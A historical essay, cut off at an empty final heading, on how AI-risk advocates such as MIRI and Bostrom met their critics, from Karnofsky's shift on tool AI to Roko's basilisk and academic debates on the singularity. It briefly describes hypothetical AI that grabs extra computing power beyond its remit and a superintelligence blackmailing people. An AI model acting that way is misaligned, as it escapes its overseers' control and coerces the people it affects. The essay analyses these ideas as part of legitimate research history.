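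Once they had cleared this up, they agreed about a surprising amount. Karnofsky was tired of people telling him that Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a short essay on the value of the far future, had shown that existential risk mattered most. The essay does not address whether enough people are already working on a risk. Yudkowsky endorsed the objection and offered to put out a joint statement. Both still rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success was enough, which Yudkowsky had named "Pascal's mugging". When Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to reduce such risks, Karnofsky said it was less than the amount held by Good Ventures, the foundation working with GiveWell. He thought existential risks were a great opportunity and badly underfunded.

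In MIRI's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change. Each had a large slice for global catastrophe and a very small one for extinction, and Yudkowsky accepted both charts. They disagreed about AI, and Karnofsky agreed that this might explain their whole disagreement. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on something that wasn't happening yet, such as an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky thought that people had made progress mostly by doing good things without knowing where they would lead, and that "visualizing where it's all going" had a really bad track record.

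His views were still hard to determine. In emails from early 2014, which Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) published in heavily edited form, he admitted that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future. He said that he had found his position difficult to convey, and that public relations wasn't the reason.

The January conversation did change his mind about whether key staff at MIRI and FHI relied on Pascal's mugging arguments. He later cited it as a reason for concluding that they did not, and that they expected to defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. The change was modest, since he had already noted in 2012 that Yudkowsky rejected such arguments.

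### Karnofsky's explanation in 2016

In September 2016, Karnofsky published a short account of his change of mind and a much longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had first heard about AI risk in 2007. He found the idea fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI would not necessarily be friendly, but he felt unqualified to judge it. He looked for people who were qualified, and hardly any of them endorsed MIRI. He inferred that the experts had strong arguments against it and were not bothering to make them.

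The tool argument was his best guess at what those arguments were. He had tried it on friends in technical fields, and they often found it intuitive. The 2012 exchange moved him so little partly because even a perfect answer on tool AI would have eliminated only one possible reason for the experts' silence, and he would still have assumed there was another.

Karnofsky began to change his mind when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or were afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing those concerns. GiveWell started a brief investigation in January 2014. That June, Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to find out whether the inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now", and guessed that it didn't.

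Karnofsky described *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic influence. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. If experts had a refutation, they would have had good reason to present it then, but Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

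Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced Karnofsky that there were no strong hidden counterarguments to Bostrom. He didn't treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was too broad. He now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI.

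Progress in machine learning had also weakened Karnofsky's confidence in tools. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make it easier to build an agent than a tool. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. Yudkowsky had warned him in 2012 that a planning program would be hard to understand. Karnofsky had thought this possible but unlikely, until the excitement over the new methods changed his mind.

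He listed MIRI's improvement last among the other factors. He said MIRI had addressed some of his criticisms, particularly about its lack of focus, and that this had improved his general impression. He didn't say that MIRI had made the changes because of him.

Karnofsky had also become more open to simple, logical arguments with strange conclusions, even where nobody could test them by trial and error. In 2007 he believed that people rarely achieve much without trying things and adjusting to the results, but he then read more history. Jeremy Bentham had used fairly simple logic to reach moral conclusions that many people found repugnant, such as that homosexuality should be decriminalized, and Karnofsky thought a remarkable number of them looked prescient. Research institutions such as Bell Labs had produced great value by pursuing distant goals under little competitive pressure. He still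 preferred projects that allow for feedback, but no longer thought feedback was essential.

Karnofsky remembered his old views as fairly coherent and said that new observations had changed his mind, not anyone exposing a fallacy. His critics had pointed out possible fallacies over the years, and he had considered at the time whether he was being stubborn or avoiding people of low status. He did not think that someone who still held his old views was necessarily unreasonable.

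### How far the explanation holds up

People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and Karnofsky wrote this account after Open Philanthropy had begun making grants based on his new views, so he had an interest in making the change look well reasoned. But he didn't invent the main explanation afterwards. In May 2012 he had said that impressive endorsements were one thing that might win him over, and in his June 2014 remark he was already asking the question about expert silence, before the book appeared. There are also records of the investigation, including GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), in which Steinhardt also took part.

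The same record makes one piece of his evidence look weaker. Russell was already on CSER's advisory board by February 2014, so he was neither neutral nor new to the argument when he agreed with Bostrom that year.

Karnofsky's main inference also has a gap. He first took the experts' silence to mean that they had good counterarguments, and later took the lack of good counterarguments in public to mean that they had none. The later reading is better supported, because far more people had heard the case by 2015. Still, a researcher who thought the subject silly had little reason to review Bostrom's book, and Karnofsky said that successful machine learning researchers had often been too busy to think about long-term risks. If so, their failure to refute the argument mostly shows that few of them had examined it, and is weak evidence that it is right.

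The practical lesson he drew seems more secure. He would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as proof that an argument was bad, and quicker to investigate for himself. He still refused to bet on strange ideas he hadn't looked into thoroughly.

Karnofsky also said that his social circle had changed. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI before joining Open Philanthropy and who introduced him to other people's views. Karnofsky considered this a relatively minor factor, though he is not the best judge of that. Beckstead and Amodei had both commented on the draft of his 2012 critique, so he already had such contacts when he was a critic, but they had not been enough to change his mind.

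Those ties later became much closer. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. By August 2025 he was a member of technical staff at Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025). He had also married Daniela Amodei, who founded the company with her brother Dario and others. Anthropic did not exist in 2016, so it can't have influenced his account from that year, but he now has a personal and professional stake in a company building AI when he speaks about AI risk.

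## Which responses to critics backfired?

Jonah Sinick and Alexander Kruel, who both commented on Holden Karnofsky's draft in 2012, had criticized the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in August 2010. They had none of Karnofsky's influence with donors, and nobody at the Institute prepared an official reply to either. Their criticism also came at a bad time, a few weeks after Yudkowsky had deleted another user's post. The deletion probably hurt his reputation more than anything Sinick or Kruel wrote.

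### The deleted post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, built to carry out humanity's considered wishes, might punish people who had known about existential risk and had not given all their spare money to reducing it. Roko concluded that nobody should build that kind of AI. The threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so reading the argument supposedly put someone in danger. People later called it "Roko's basilisk" after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

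Most commenters rejected the argument, objecting that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by torturing people for their past decisions. Yudkowsky's reply, which Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, was much angrier. He called Roko an idiot and told him in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him. He said the post might give some distant superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat, and might give people "horrible nightmares", which Roko had reported one person at the Institute was already having. Yudkowsky then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site for several years.

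Roko left LessWrong and removed everything else he had written there. One newcomer called this a serious loss, because Roko was among the few contributors who could write for people outside the group. A long-time reader began to seriously consider whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy. Another reader, commenting on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, doubted there had been any disaster. This commenter thought that hardly anyone at the Singularity Summit that August would have heard about the deletion unless they already read LessWrong, and didn't expect anyone to publish an account of it.

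Within months of LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, an anonymous editor added a mocking paragraph to RationalWiki, a skeptics' website, about an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it. The paragraph grew into a separate article. Because LessWrong's users couldn't discuss the subject on their own site, RationalWiki was the main source on it for several years. RationalWiki also got the argument backwards, presenting it as a reason to support Yudkowsky's work when Roko had meant it as a reason to oppose his plans. In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* ran an article called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and in November the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk too.

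*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* puts much of the blame for those misconceptions on the ban. *Slate* described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" without showing that many of them believed the argument. But the mistake was easy to make. In the comment announcing the ban, Yudkowsky had written that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things". Anyone who read that could reasonably conclude that he took the threat seriously.

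Eliezer Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in 2014 that he had always thought Roko's own scenario was obviously wrong, but that he had believed some variant of it might be dangerous and had failed to make the difference clear. He said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko before deleting the post. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he also called the removal "a huge mistake".

Yudkowsky defended his response by arguing that people shouldn't spread ideas that might hurt whoever hears them. Roko apparently believed his idea could get its readers tortured, yet he posted it on the public internet. The rule is sensible, but Yudkowsky applied it badly whether or not the idea was dangerous. Shouting at Roko in public drew attention to the argument, which was a mistake if somebody might have repaired it and made it work. If nobody could, he had no reason to keep the ban for years.

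Some people took the affair as proof that censorship always fails on the internet. One reader objected that nobody hears about the times it succeeds, citing a Reddit forum where a bot removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky might have avoided a backlash if he had quietly removed one comment, but he removed a whole post that many people had already read, after telling them how important it was.

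Yudkowsky didn't handle the later publicity much better. In 2014 he banned several members of LessWrong's Facebook group without warning. One of them complained in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, that several of those banned had talked about the *Slate* article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing people who made more than one stupid comment, and that people mocking the basilisk were a legitimate target. Another banned member had spent months wondering what he had done wrong. Yudkowsky also posted a long attack on RationalWiki in a Reddit discussion of the comic, which had not mentioned RationalWiki. The moderators deleted his comment and later restored an edited version.

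Coverage continued with The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, which introduced the basilisk to people with no interest in AI risk. An academic article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, examined such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* described the basilisk as an "unhinged" belief from Yudkowsky's website, using it against him and Soares after they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. RationalWiki's editor had made a similar assumption about the basilisk some fifteen years earlier.

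It is mostly guesswork whether the Institute lost researchers or donors over the affair. The reader who had wondered about Yudkowsky's sanity kept reading LessWrong. Another reader was even grateful, because the basilisk had shown him that Yudkowsky was human, though he still trusted Yudkowsky's judgment over his own.

### Sinick and the cost of sounding arrogant

Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics, posted under the name multifoliaterose. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he argued that Yudkowsky was putting people off the whole subject of existential risk. He reasoned that someone who hears a speaker make one unbelievable claim will discount the speaker's other claims, and that other people will then avoid the subject so they aren't associated with it.

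Sinick's main example was Yudkowsky's statement that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take over responsibility for getting the planet through safely, and a colleague would watch for another Yudkowsky to continue the work. Yudkowsky added that he didn't yet know of anybody else capable of it. Sinick objected that outsiders couldn't check this claim and would suspect Yudkowsky of grabbing at status, though he did not say it was false. Sinick believed donations to the Institute were doing more harm than good, and he advised donors to withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be more careful.

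Sinick had already raised the matter privately with Vassar. He understood Vassar to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. Sinick acknowledged that he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to correct him in public. If Sinick had understood correctly, Vassar's answer probably helped prompt him to complain publicly.

One public reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, made a milder version of the same argument. He would rather have "a few really good rationalists as allies" than many mediocre ones who lost interest, so he was thinking about the top 5% of people, not the average. That made some sense for an organization that needed a handful of exceptional researchers. But Sinick was worried about exceptional people too. He said that most people he knew who matched his intelligence were much less open to strange ideas, but could still be useful. Another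 commenter pointed out that the Institute might eventually need government funders, technology companies and military decision-makers, who wouldn't all be in Yudkowsky's top 5%.

Yudkowsky's supporters also defended his candor. One said he used to hold his breath during Yudkowsky's video interviews, expecting Yudkowsky to dodge any question he couldn't answer without sounding mad, but came to admire him for answering directly. The comment seems to have delighted Yudkowsky, who replied that anyone who wanted the Institute's staff to be hypocritical in public was working to disintegrate it, even if unintentionally. This was unfair to Sinick, who hadn't asked anybody to lie. He could consistently want the staff to answer honestly when asked and to volunteer less about their own importance.

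Neither side could show how many people Yudkowsky attracted or repelled. Sinick relied on the mathematicians he had met, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. One commenter, however, had become interested in AI risk only because Yudkowsky's essays on rationality were so clear. LessWrong was a poor place to settle the question because people Yudkowsky had repelled were unlikely to be there. Carl Shulman accepted that the Institute had somewhat damaged the subject's reputation but thought its overall effect was positive.

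Some of the discussion can't have reassured newcomers. Two commenters argued over how many items on published checklists for identifying cults fit LessWrong. Somebody else thought it was a good sign that critics were ready to speak up. Another commenter, more usefully, questioned whether public relations was the real problem. Epidemiologists have to satisfy peer reviewers and government funders, so they face rigorous criticism before they speak to the public. The Institute needed better support for its claims, which better manners would not provide.

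Sinick posted three more criticisms in quick succession, some of them personal. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, published that October, he listed eight mistakes of his own. He had started posting during the Singularity Summit, when the Institute's staff were too busy to answer, so some supporters thought he was trying to ambush them. He had written while angry, praised too little, and hadn't shown his drafts to anyone on the other side. He had also compared the Institute with charities in poor countries, which convinced some readers that he wanted to draw money away from existential risk altogether.

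He changed his view of the Institute largely because of long conversations with Shulman, a visiting fellow there, which did more to persuade him than Yudkowsky's defense of his own choice of audience. Shulman's explanations of what the Institute did showed him that he had "crucial misconceptions" about its work and had misread some of its policies. In February 2014 he added a note to the original post, saying that he still considered his concerns legitimate but had overestimated their importance, and that they no longer applied to MIRI.

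### Kruel and the experts

Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, also started out on fairly good terms with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). He described himself as a supporter and donor who was looking for the best arguments against it because almost nobody else was. He said he had no formal education beyond primary school. In his post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, he asked whether he was just supposed to believe Yudkowsky, when so many things he had believed before had made sense and turned out to be wrong. The post drew more than 500 comments.

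Yudkowsky first asked whether Kruel had done the reading. He said it was no surprise that Kruel didn't trust the Institute if he hadn't read enough to notice that the science fiction writer Charles Stross "isn't in our league". Yudkowsky also asked him to pick one point and show where the existing argument failed, which was a reasonable request. But the reading consisted of hundreds of blog posts, and two months later Goertzel complained that he had looked through them without finding a clear argument. The remark about Stross also sounds like the attitude Karnofsky later criticized when he accused the Institute of discounting outsiders.

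Kruel could not judge the technical arguments himself, so he emailed people who might be able to. He published their answers from 2011 to 2013, according to the dates in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people. Most were AI researchers, including Nils Nilsson, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Pei Wang and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Some came from other fields, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

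In the latest version of the questions, Kruel asked them to name the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being about as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He asked how likely such an AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. He also asked how likely self-modifying AI was to cause human extinction within a century if nobody had proved it safe.

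The answers varied widely. Legg told Kruel that he considered AI the most worrying risk of the century. By contrast, *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, from the AI institute IIIM, presented John Laird's and Kristinn Thórisson's answers as helping to dispel old fears about AI. One commenter on the series answered the extinction question by multiplying six rough probabilities to get 0.0045%, but noted that the figure covered only one narrow scenario. The series can't really serve as a poll, because Kruel revised the questions along the way and published only the people who chose to answer. But he did present the Institute's claims to dozens of experts and record what they thought.

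Some LessWrong users worried that Kruel was making a bad impression, and could hardly think of a better way to prejudice researchers against the subject than a "wacky letter" full of absurd-sounding claims. Kruel replied that nobody could ask about these things without sounding a bit wacky. He had asked LessWrong's users to improve the questions and had emailed the Institute for help with researchers' replies. Muehlhauser had listed the project among useful things for volunteers to do. According to LessWrong's edit history, somebody changed the page to call the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out", and somebody later removed the words. The critics gave no example of a researcher whom Kruel had put off, and 36 people answered his questions.

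Relations got worse anyway. By August 2012 Kruel was keeping an index of his critical posts. He also put up a page of embarrassing quotations from Yudkowsky and a post arguing that Yudkowsky had narcissistic tendencies. Yudkowsky warned a LessWrong contributor who was debating the user XiXiDu that this was Alexander Kruel, and described Kruel and another critic as "irredeemable". He said he didn't want the contributor to get discouraged by thinking such people were typical. One reader thought publishing a critic's name looked like intimidation, although Kruel's profile already gave it. The contributor already knew who Kruel was, and said the debate was useful because it forced him to turn his assumptions into arguments.

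It is hard to say how much Yudkowsky's first reply contributed to this. Kruel said he often felt compelled to answer what people wrote about him, and that many of his posts responded to personal attacks. A LessWrong member answered that Kruel had spent years insulting people for disagreeing with him and was now complaining that it hurt. Both accounts may be partly true. A friendlier reply in 2010 might have kept Kruel as a donor who asked awkward questions, but Sinick also met plenty of hostility and did not react the same way.

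In November 2014, a few days after the *xkcd* comic, Kruel asked for a truce in *Breaking the vicious cycle*. He said the dispute was damaging his health and offered to put a MIRI statement of any length at the top of any of his posts. Muehlhauser was not sure MIRI wanted to do this. He thought Kruel's work was an uneven mixture of fairly reasonable criticism, deliberate distortion and irrelevant attacks on Yudkowsky's character. Kruel apologized and deleted both the quotations and the post about Yudkowsky's personality.

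Yudkowsky offered Kruel two ways to end the dispute. Kruel could post a notice saying that Yudkowsky was decent and honest and that Kruel regretted quoting him selectively, or he could delete his site and never mention MIRI again. If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would tell people about Kruel's "one-sided vendetta" if his name came up. Yudkowsky also urged him to see a therapist. One reader, who thought that the sparring between Kruel and MIRI had done a great deal of harm, told Yudkowsky there were nicer ways to say some of this. Still, Kruel removed more posts and added a version of the notice to his site, and Yudkowsky agreed not to speak ill of him unless something new went wrong.

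The truce didn't settle anything about AI. Someone soon noticed that Kruel had edited some of his remaining posts to attack unnamed "AI risk advocates" instead of MIRI, and considered the edited posts more disingenuous than the originals.

The best evidence that Kruel's campaign did practical harm came from a doctoral student in applied ethics who wanted to cite Yudkowsky. People who had searched for Yudkowsky's name and found the "crazy quotes" advised the student to leave him out. The student estimated that working around this had taken a month or two, but later said that part of the delay came from having to address another philosopher who had written on the same issue. By then Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*. The student had recently persuaded a computer science graduate who had been skeptical for years that superintelligence was feasible, and credited the book with much of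 the change in attitudes.

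## Did journals, books and workshops draw out better objections?

One advantage of formal publication was that a student could cite *Superintelligence* without a supervisor finding a page of embarrassing quotations. Another was that journals and academic publishers might attract critics who knew the subject and would set out their objections properly. But the first large group of AI researchers to study AI risk did so without the risk organizations.

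### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Margaret Boden. None came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Members reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion, but their interim report names only two authors, Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov.

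After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism but thought their own case much less urgent. The biologists had faced a sudden advance, while AI researchers admitted that progress in their field was rather disappointing.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. Some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and estimate how likely it was. The group also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It seems odd to plan this reassurance before doing the research. The interim report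 doesn't explain why scientists felt comfortable, so the Institute had little to answer.

The panel did agree that researchers should learn to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, which was close to what the Institute wanted. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that project back to the panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and seemed too alarmist. Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception starting to work.

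### Chalmers and his commentators

The philosopher David Chalmers made it easier for skeptics to say what they rejected. He had first come across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and he presented his argument at the Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit before publishing it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He wanted to put a discussion that had mostly taken place outside universities on a more rigorous footing. His argument had three premises:

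1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than people, which he called AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument allowed for "defeaters", such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the next system. The journal published 26 articles in response. In his reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted skeptics and three mild ones. Only three of the seven had engaged with his argument in detail.

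One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of improvements will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that he had defined the steps so that each was at least some fixed size, δ. That answers the objection as McDermott stated it, but a definition can't ensure that there will always be another step of that size. For that, Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis: if a designer's intelligence rises by δ, the intelligence of the systems it can design also rises by δ. He thought his whole argument might depend on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

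He also argued that even if AI designs did reach a limit, machines could still become faster and more numerous. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond any person, even if its design was no cleverer than a human's.

Selmer Bringsjord argued instead from the theory of computation. He said that ordinary computers can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve, so AI could never produce AI++. Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously without any change in this kind of computing power. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers in this sense, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. This reply seems decisive, because Bringsjord's objection works only with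 a very unusual definition of intelligence.

Igor Aleksander thought that designers would need complete knowledge of the human mind before they could surpass it. Chalmers suggested that machine learning might offer a different route. Language models have since provided support for his view, because their developers had nothing like a complete theory of human psychology.

The objection that did most to change Chalmers's case came from two people on his own side, Nick Bostrom and the Institute's Carl Shulman. Chalmers had argued that evolution produced intelligence, so people could probably produce it too, by a similar artificial process. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the evolution of intelligence might have been an extraordinary fluke. People would still find themselves on a planet where it had happened, because no one would exist to notice its absence elsewhere. Partly for this reason,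 Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on the prospect of simulating a brain.

Chalmers raised a good objection of his own to Goertzel's "AI Nanny", an AI meant to hold back more advanced AI. He argued that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have an ordinary AI that was one level smarter.

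One of the responses that interested Chalmers most came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley, not from the journal. The teacher suggested applying the argument to teaching. If someone could train a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects that, and Chalmers thought the likely reason was that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that brains have limits. AI design may well be different, but the comparison tests the proportionality thesis, which the commentators had neglected.

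The AI researchers in the symposium weren't typical of their field. Chalmers classified six of the eight as endorsing the singularity or discussing it sympathetically, and only McDermott and Aleksander as skeptics. Nobody from the AAAI panel contributed. The journal published careful objections from philosophers, but almost nothing from the people who had told AAAI that they felt comfortable.

### Hanson's response in "Singularity Hypotheses"

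The book *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Eden, Moor and colleagues edited in 2012, was better designed for disagreement. Most chapters have a short response from another contributor. For example, Yudkowsky answered a chapter that predicted a slowdown, and the philosopher Colin Allen answered Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI. The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's report, with responses from Vernor Vinge and Itamar Arel. But the contents pages list no rejoinders, so authors had to answer their critics elsewhere.

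The Institute was well represented, and MIRI later counted four of the chapters among its publications. In one of them, *Intelligence explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that there is a good chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. They thought that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and that a controlled one would do enormous good. Robin Hanson's response to the 26-page chapter is two pages long.

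Hanson argued, in a departure from his 2008 case, that the concern raised in the chapter had little to do with AI. Human power has grown faster and faster, he wrote, and values have changed faster along with it, so people increasingly share their lifetimes with younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. He quoted the chapter's warning about AI with "descendants" in place of the machines, and it still made sense.

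Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted much more certainty than that, and wanted the world to slow down until they could get it. Hanson called people with this aim "value totalitarians", comparing them to rulers who give up economic growth to keep political control. He also doubted that the plan would work, because it required AI with a transparent design to arrive early and be efficient. It also required either that every team choose good values, or that the first team to succeed choose them and stop all the others. He was wary of the power this would take, though he admitted that the approach deserved consideration.

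The comparison with children was the weaker part of his response, but it was a common reaction. In the October 2013 conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky said someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had asked him why he wanted an AI's goals to stay stable, and the discussion had moved on to the idea that our children should go their own way. Chalmers had already answered Hanson's related proposal that people could protect themselves with contracts and laws, as older generations do. He said people might have nothing to offer far more powerful machines, which might have no reason to respect human law, and that the history of indigenous societies and their invaders was not encouraging.

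More replies came when somebody posted Hanson's response on LessWrong under the title *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. The poster pointed out that someone can call a computer virus a descendant without owing it what parents owe a child. The poster also argued that whoever builds an AI shapes its values either way, so choosing friendly values is no more brainwashing than choosing unfriendly ones. Another reader noted that human generations have not usually had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their parents.

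These replies address the analogy but not the concentration of power. If the plan depends on one team stopping all the others, everyone else has to trust that team. If the team's goals are bad, a proof that its AI will faithfully pursue them makes the plan more worrying. Bill Hibbard had raised a similar fear with Muehlhauser that year.

### Who came to the Institute's workshops

The declared aims of the research workshops that began in November 2012 were to find people to hire, introduce researchers to the Institute's problems, and make progress on those problems. The workshops could also have brought skeptics and believers together, but that was not a declared aim. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in October 2013 that he wanted "a community of people who do research work", not a group of people who would influence someone else.

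In 2013, 35 researchers attended MIRI's five workshops, according to its review of the year. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Only three held faculty posts, and almost all were under 30. From June to December MIRI received 227 serious applications. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of these attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI, so the workshops were reaching new people, though these people had chosen to apply.

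The workshops did produce mathematics. Participants in April 2013 improved on earlier work about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, even though both would be better off cooperating than betraying each other. They studied programs that can read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will too. In July, participants studied methods of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, where the methods come to give a probability of one to true statements of the form "every number has this property". Their main result was negative, a proof that such a method can end up giving a probability of zero to true statements of a slightly more complicated form. The December workshop led to seven technical reports.

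None of this gave skeptics much reason to believe AI was dangerous. Muehlhauser was disappointed that so little independent work followed, and said top researchers often complained that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough. He wanted more experienced participants, who would know the related results and how to write for peer review.

Jacob Steinhardt was probably the closest thing to a critic at the April 2013 workshop, where one topic was the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty that arises when a system tries to trust a successor that reasons in the same way. Six months later he still thought MIRI regarded this as something researchers had to overcome before they could build a safe AI. Yudkowsky told him that a real AI might never run into it, and that the problem was valuable because it was precise enough for other people to start working on. Yudkowsky was puzzled that this was so hard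 to get across, and Steinhardt admitted that he had only skimmed the relevant paper. Since even a participant had misunderstood the purpose of the work, outsiders were unlikely to understand it.

Karnofsky thought MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI and less with whichever academics would pay attention. Muehlhauser was surprised, because he already considered engaging academics a large part of his job. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, partly because he believed the Foresight Institute had tried the same thing with nanotechnology and failed.

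MIRI's workshops later drew a wider range of guests. Its *Research Workshops* page lists six introductory workshops in the summer of 2015 and a 2016 series on topics such as transparency and how to specify an AI's preferences. People from Google, IBM, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon attended the transparency workshop. By the end of 2016, MIRI was also running workshops on machine learning problems, including some from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The lists don't record what the visitors thought of MIRI's views, but mainstream researchers had much more reason to attend once the topics overlapped with their own research.

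### How Bostrom answered the critics

Bostrom had the advantage of writing *Superintelligence* after most of these exchanges. Muehlhauser started a reading group on a nearly complete draft, and some workshop participants joined it.

Bostrom defined the rate at which an AI improves during a takeoff as optimization power (the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). McDermott's diminishing returns would show up as rising recalcitrance. Hanson's question was whether one project would get far ahead, and Bostrom said this depended largely on whether the takeoff was quicker than the usual gap between competitors. These ideas give both sides something more definite to estimate, though neither settles the dispute.

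He also gave tool AI, the subject of Karnofsky's dispute with the Institute, a discussion of its own. He began with the suggestion that a tool would be safe because ordinary software just does what its programmers tell it to do. In one sense that is true of all software, including the dangerous kind. If it means that software does what its programmers intended, it is often false, and people can live with the failures only because today's programs are weak. Bostrom then described two ways in which a powerful tool could go wrong:

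1. The user specifies what counts as a solution, and the program finds one that fits the description but that the user never intended.
2. The program has to plan its own search. It may work out that the search would go better with more computing power, for example, and take steps to get it.

Bostrom had a real example of a search producing a design its users didn't intend. Researchers had used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal, and it found one that acted as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. He thought it might be safer to build an agent deliberately, with a clear structure, than to get one by accident from a powerful search.

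Bostrom's argument improved on the replies of 2012 because it explained how a tool might come to pursue a goal in the world even if, as Karnofsky had said, it contained no instruction to do so. The circuit also showed that a search can produce results its users don't expect, without any deception. But the researchers noticed what the circuit was doing, which is roughly what Karnofsky expected people to do with a tool's suggestions. The second danger would be harder to catch, and Bostrom had no comparable example of it.

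Reviewers found other weaknesses. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty of making an AI behave ethically. Hanson complained that Bostrom analyzed the consequences of a fast takeoff at length but gave little argument that one was likely. He had a point, since it is much easier to describe how AI would improve rapidly if researchers were one insight away than to show that they are. Hanson was still objecting two years later in his book *The Age of Em*, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called him one of the most informed critics of a local intelligence explosion.

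### Compared with the blogs

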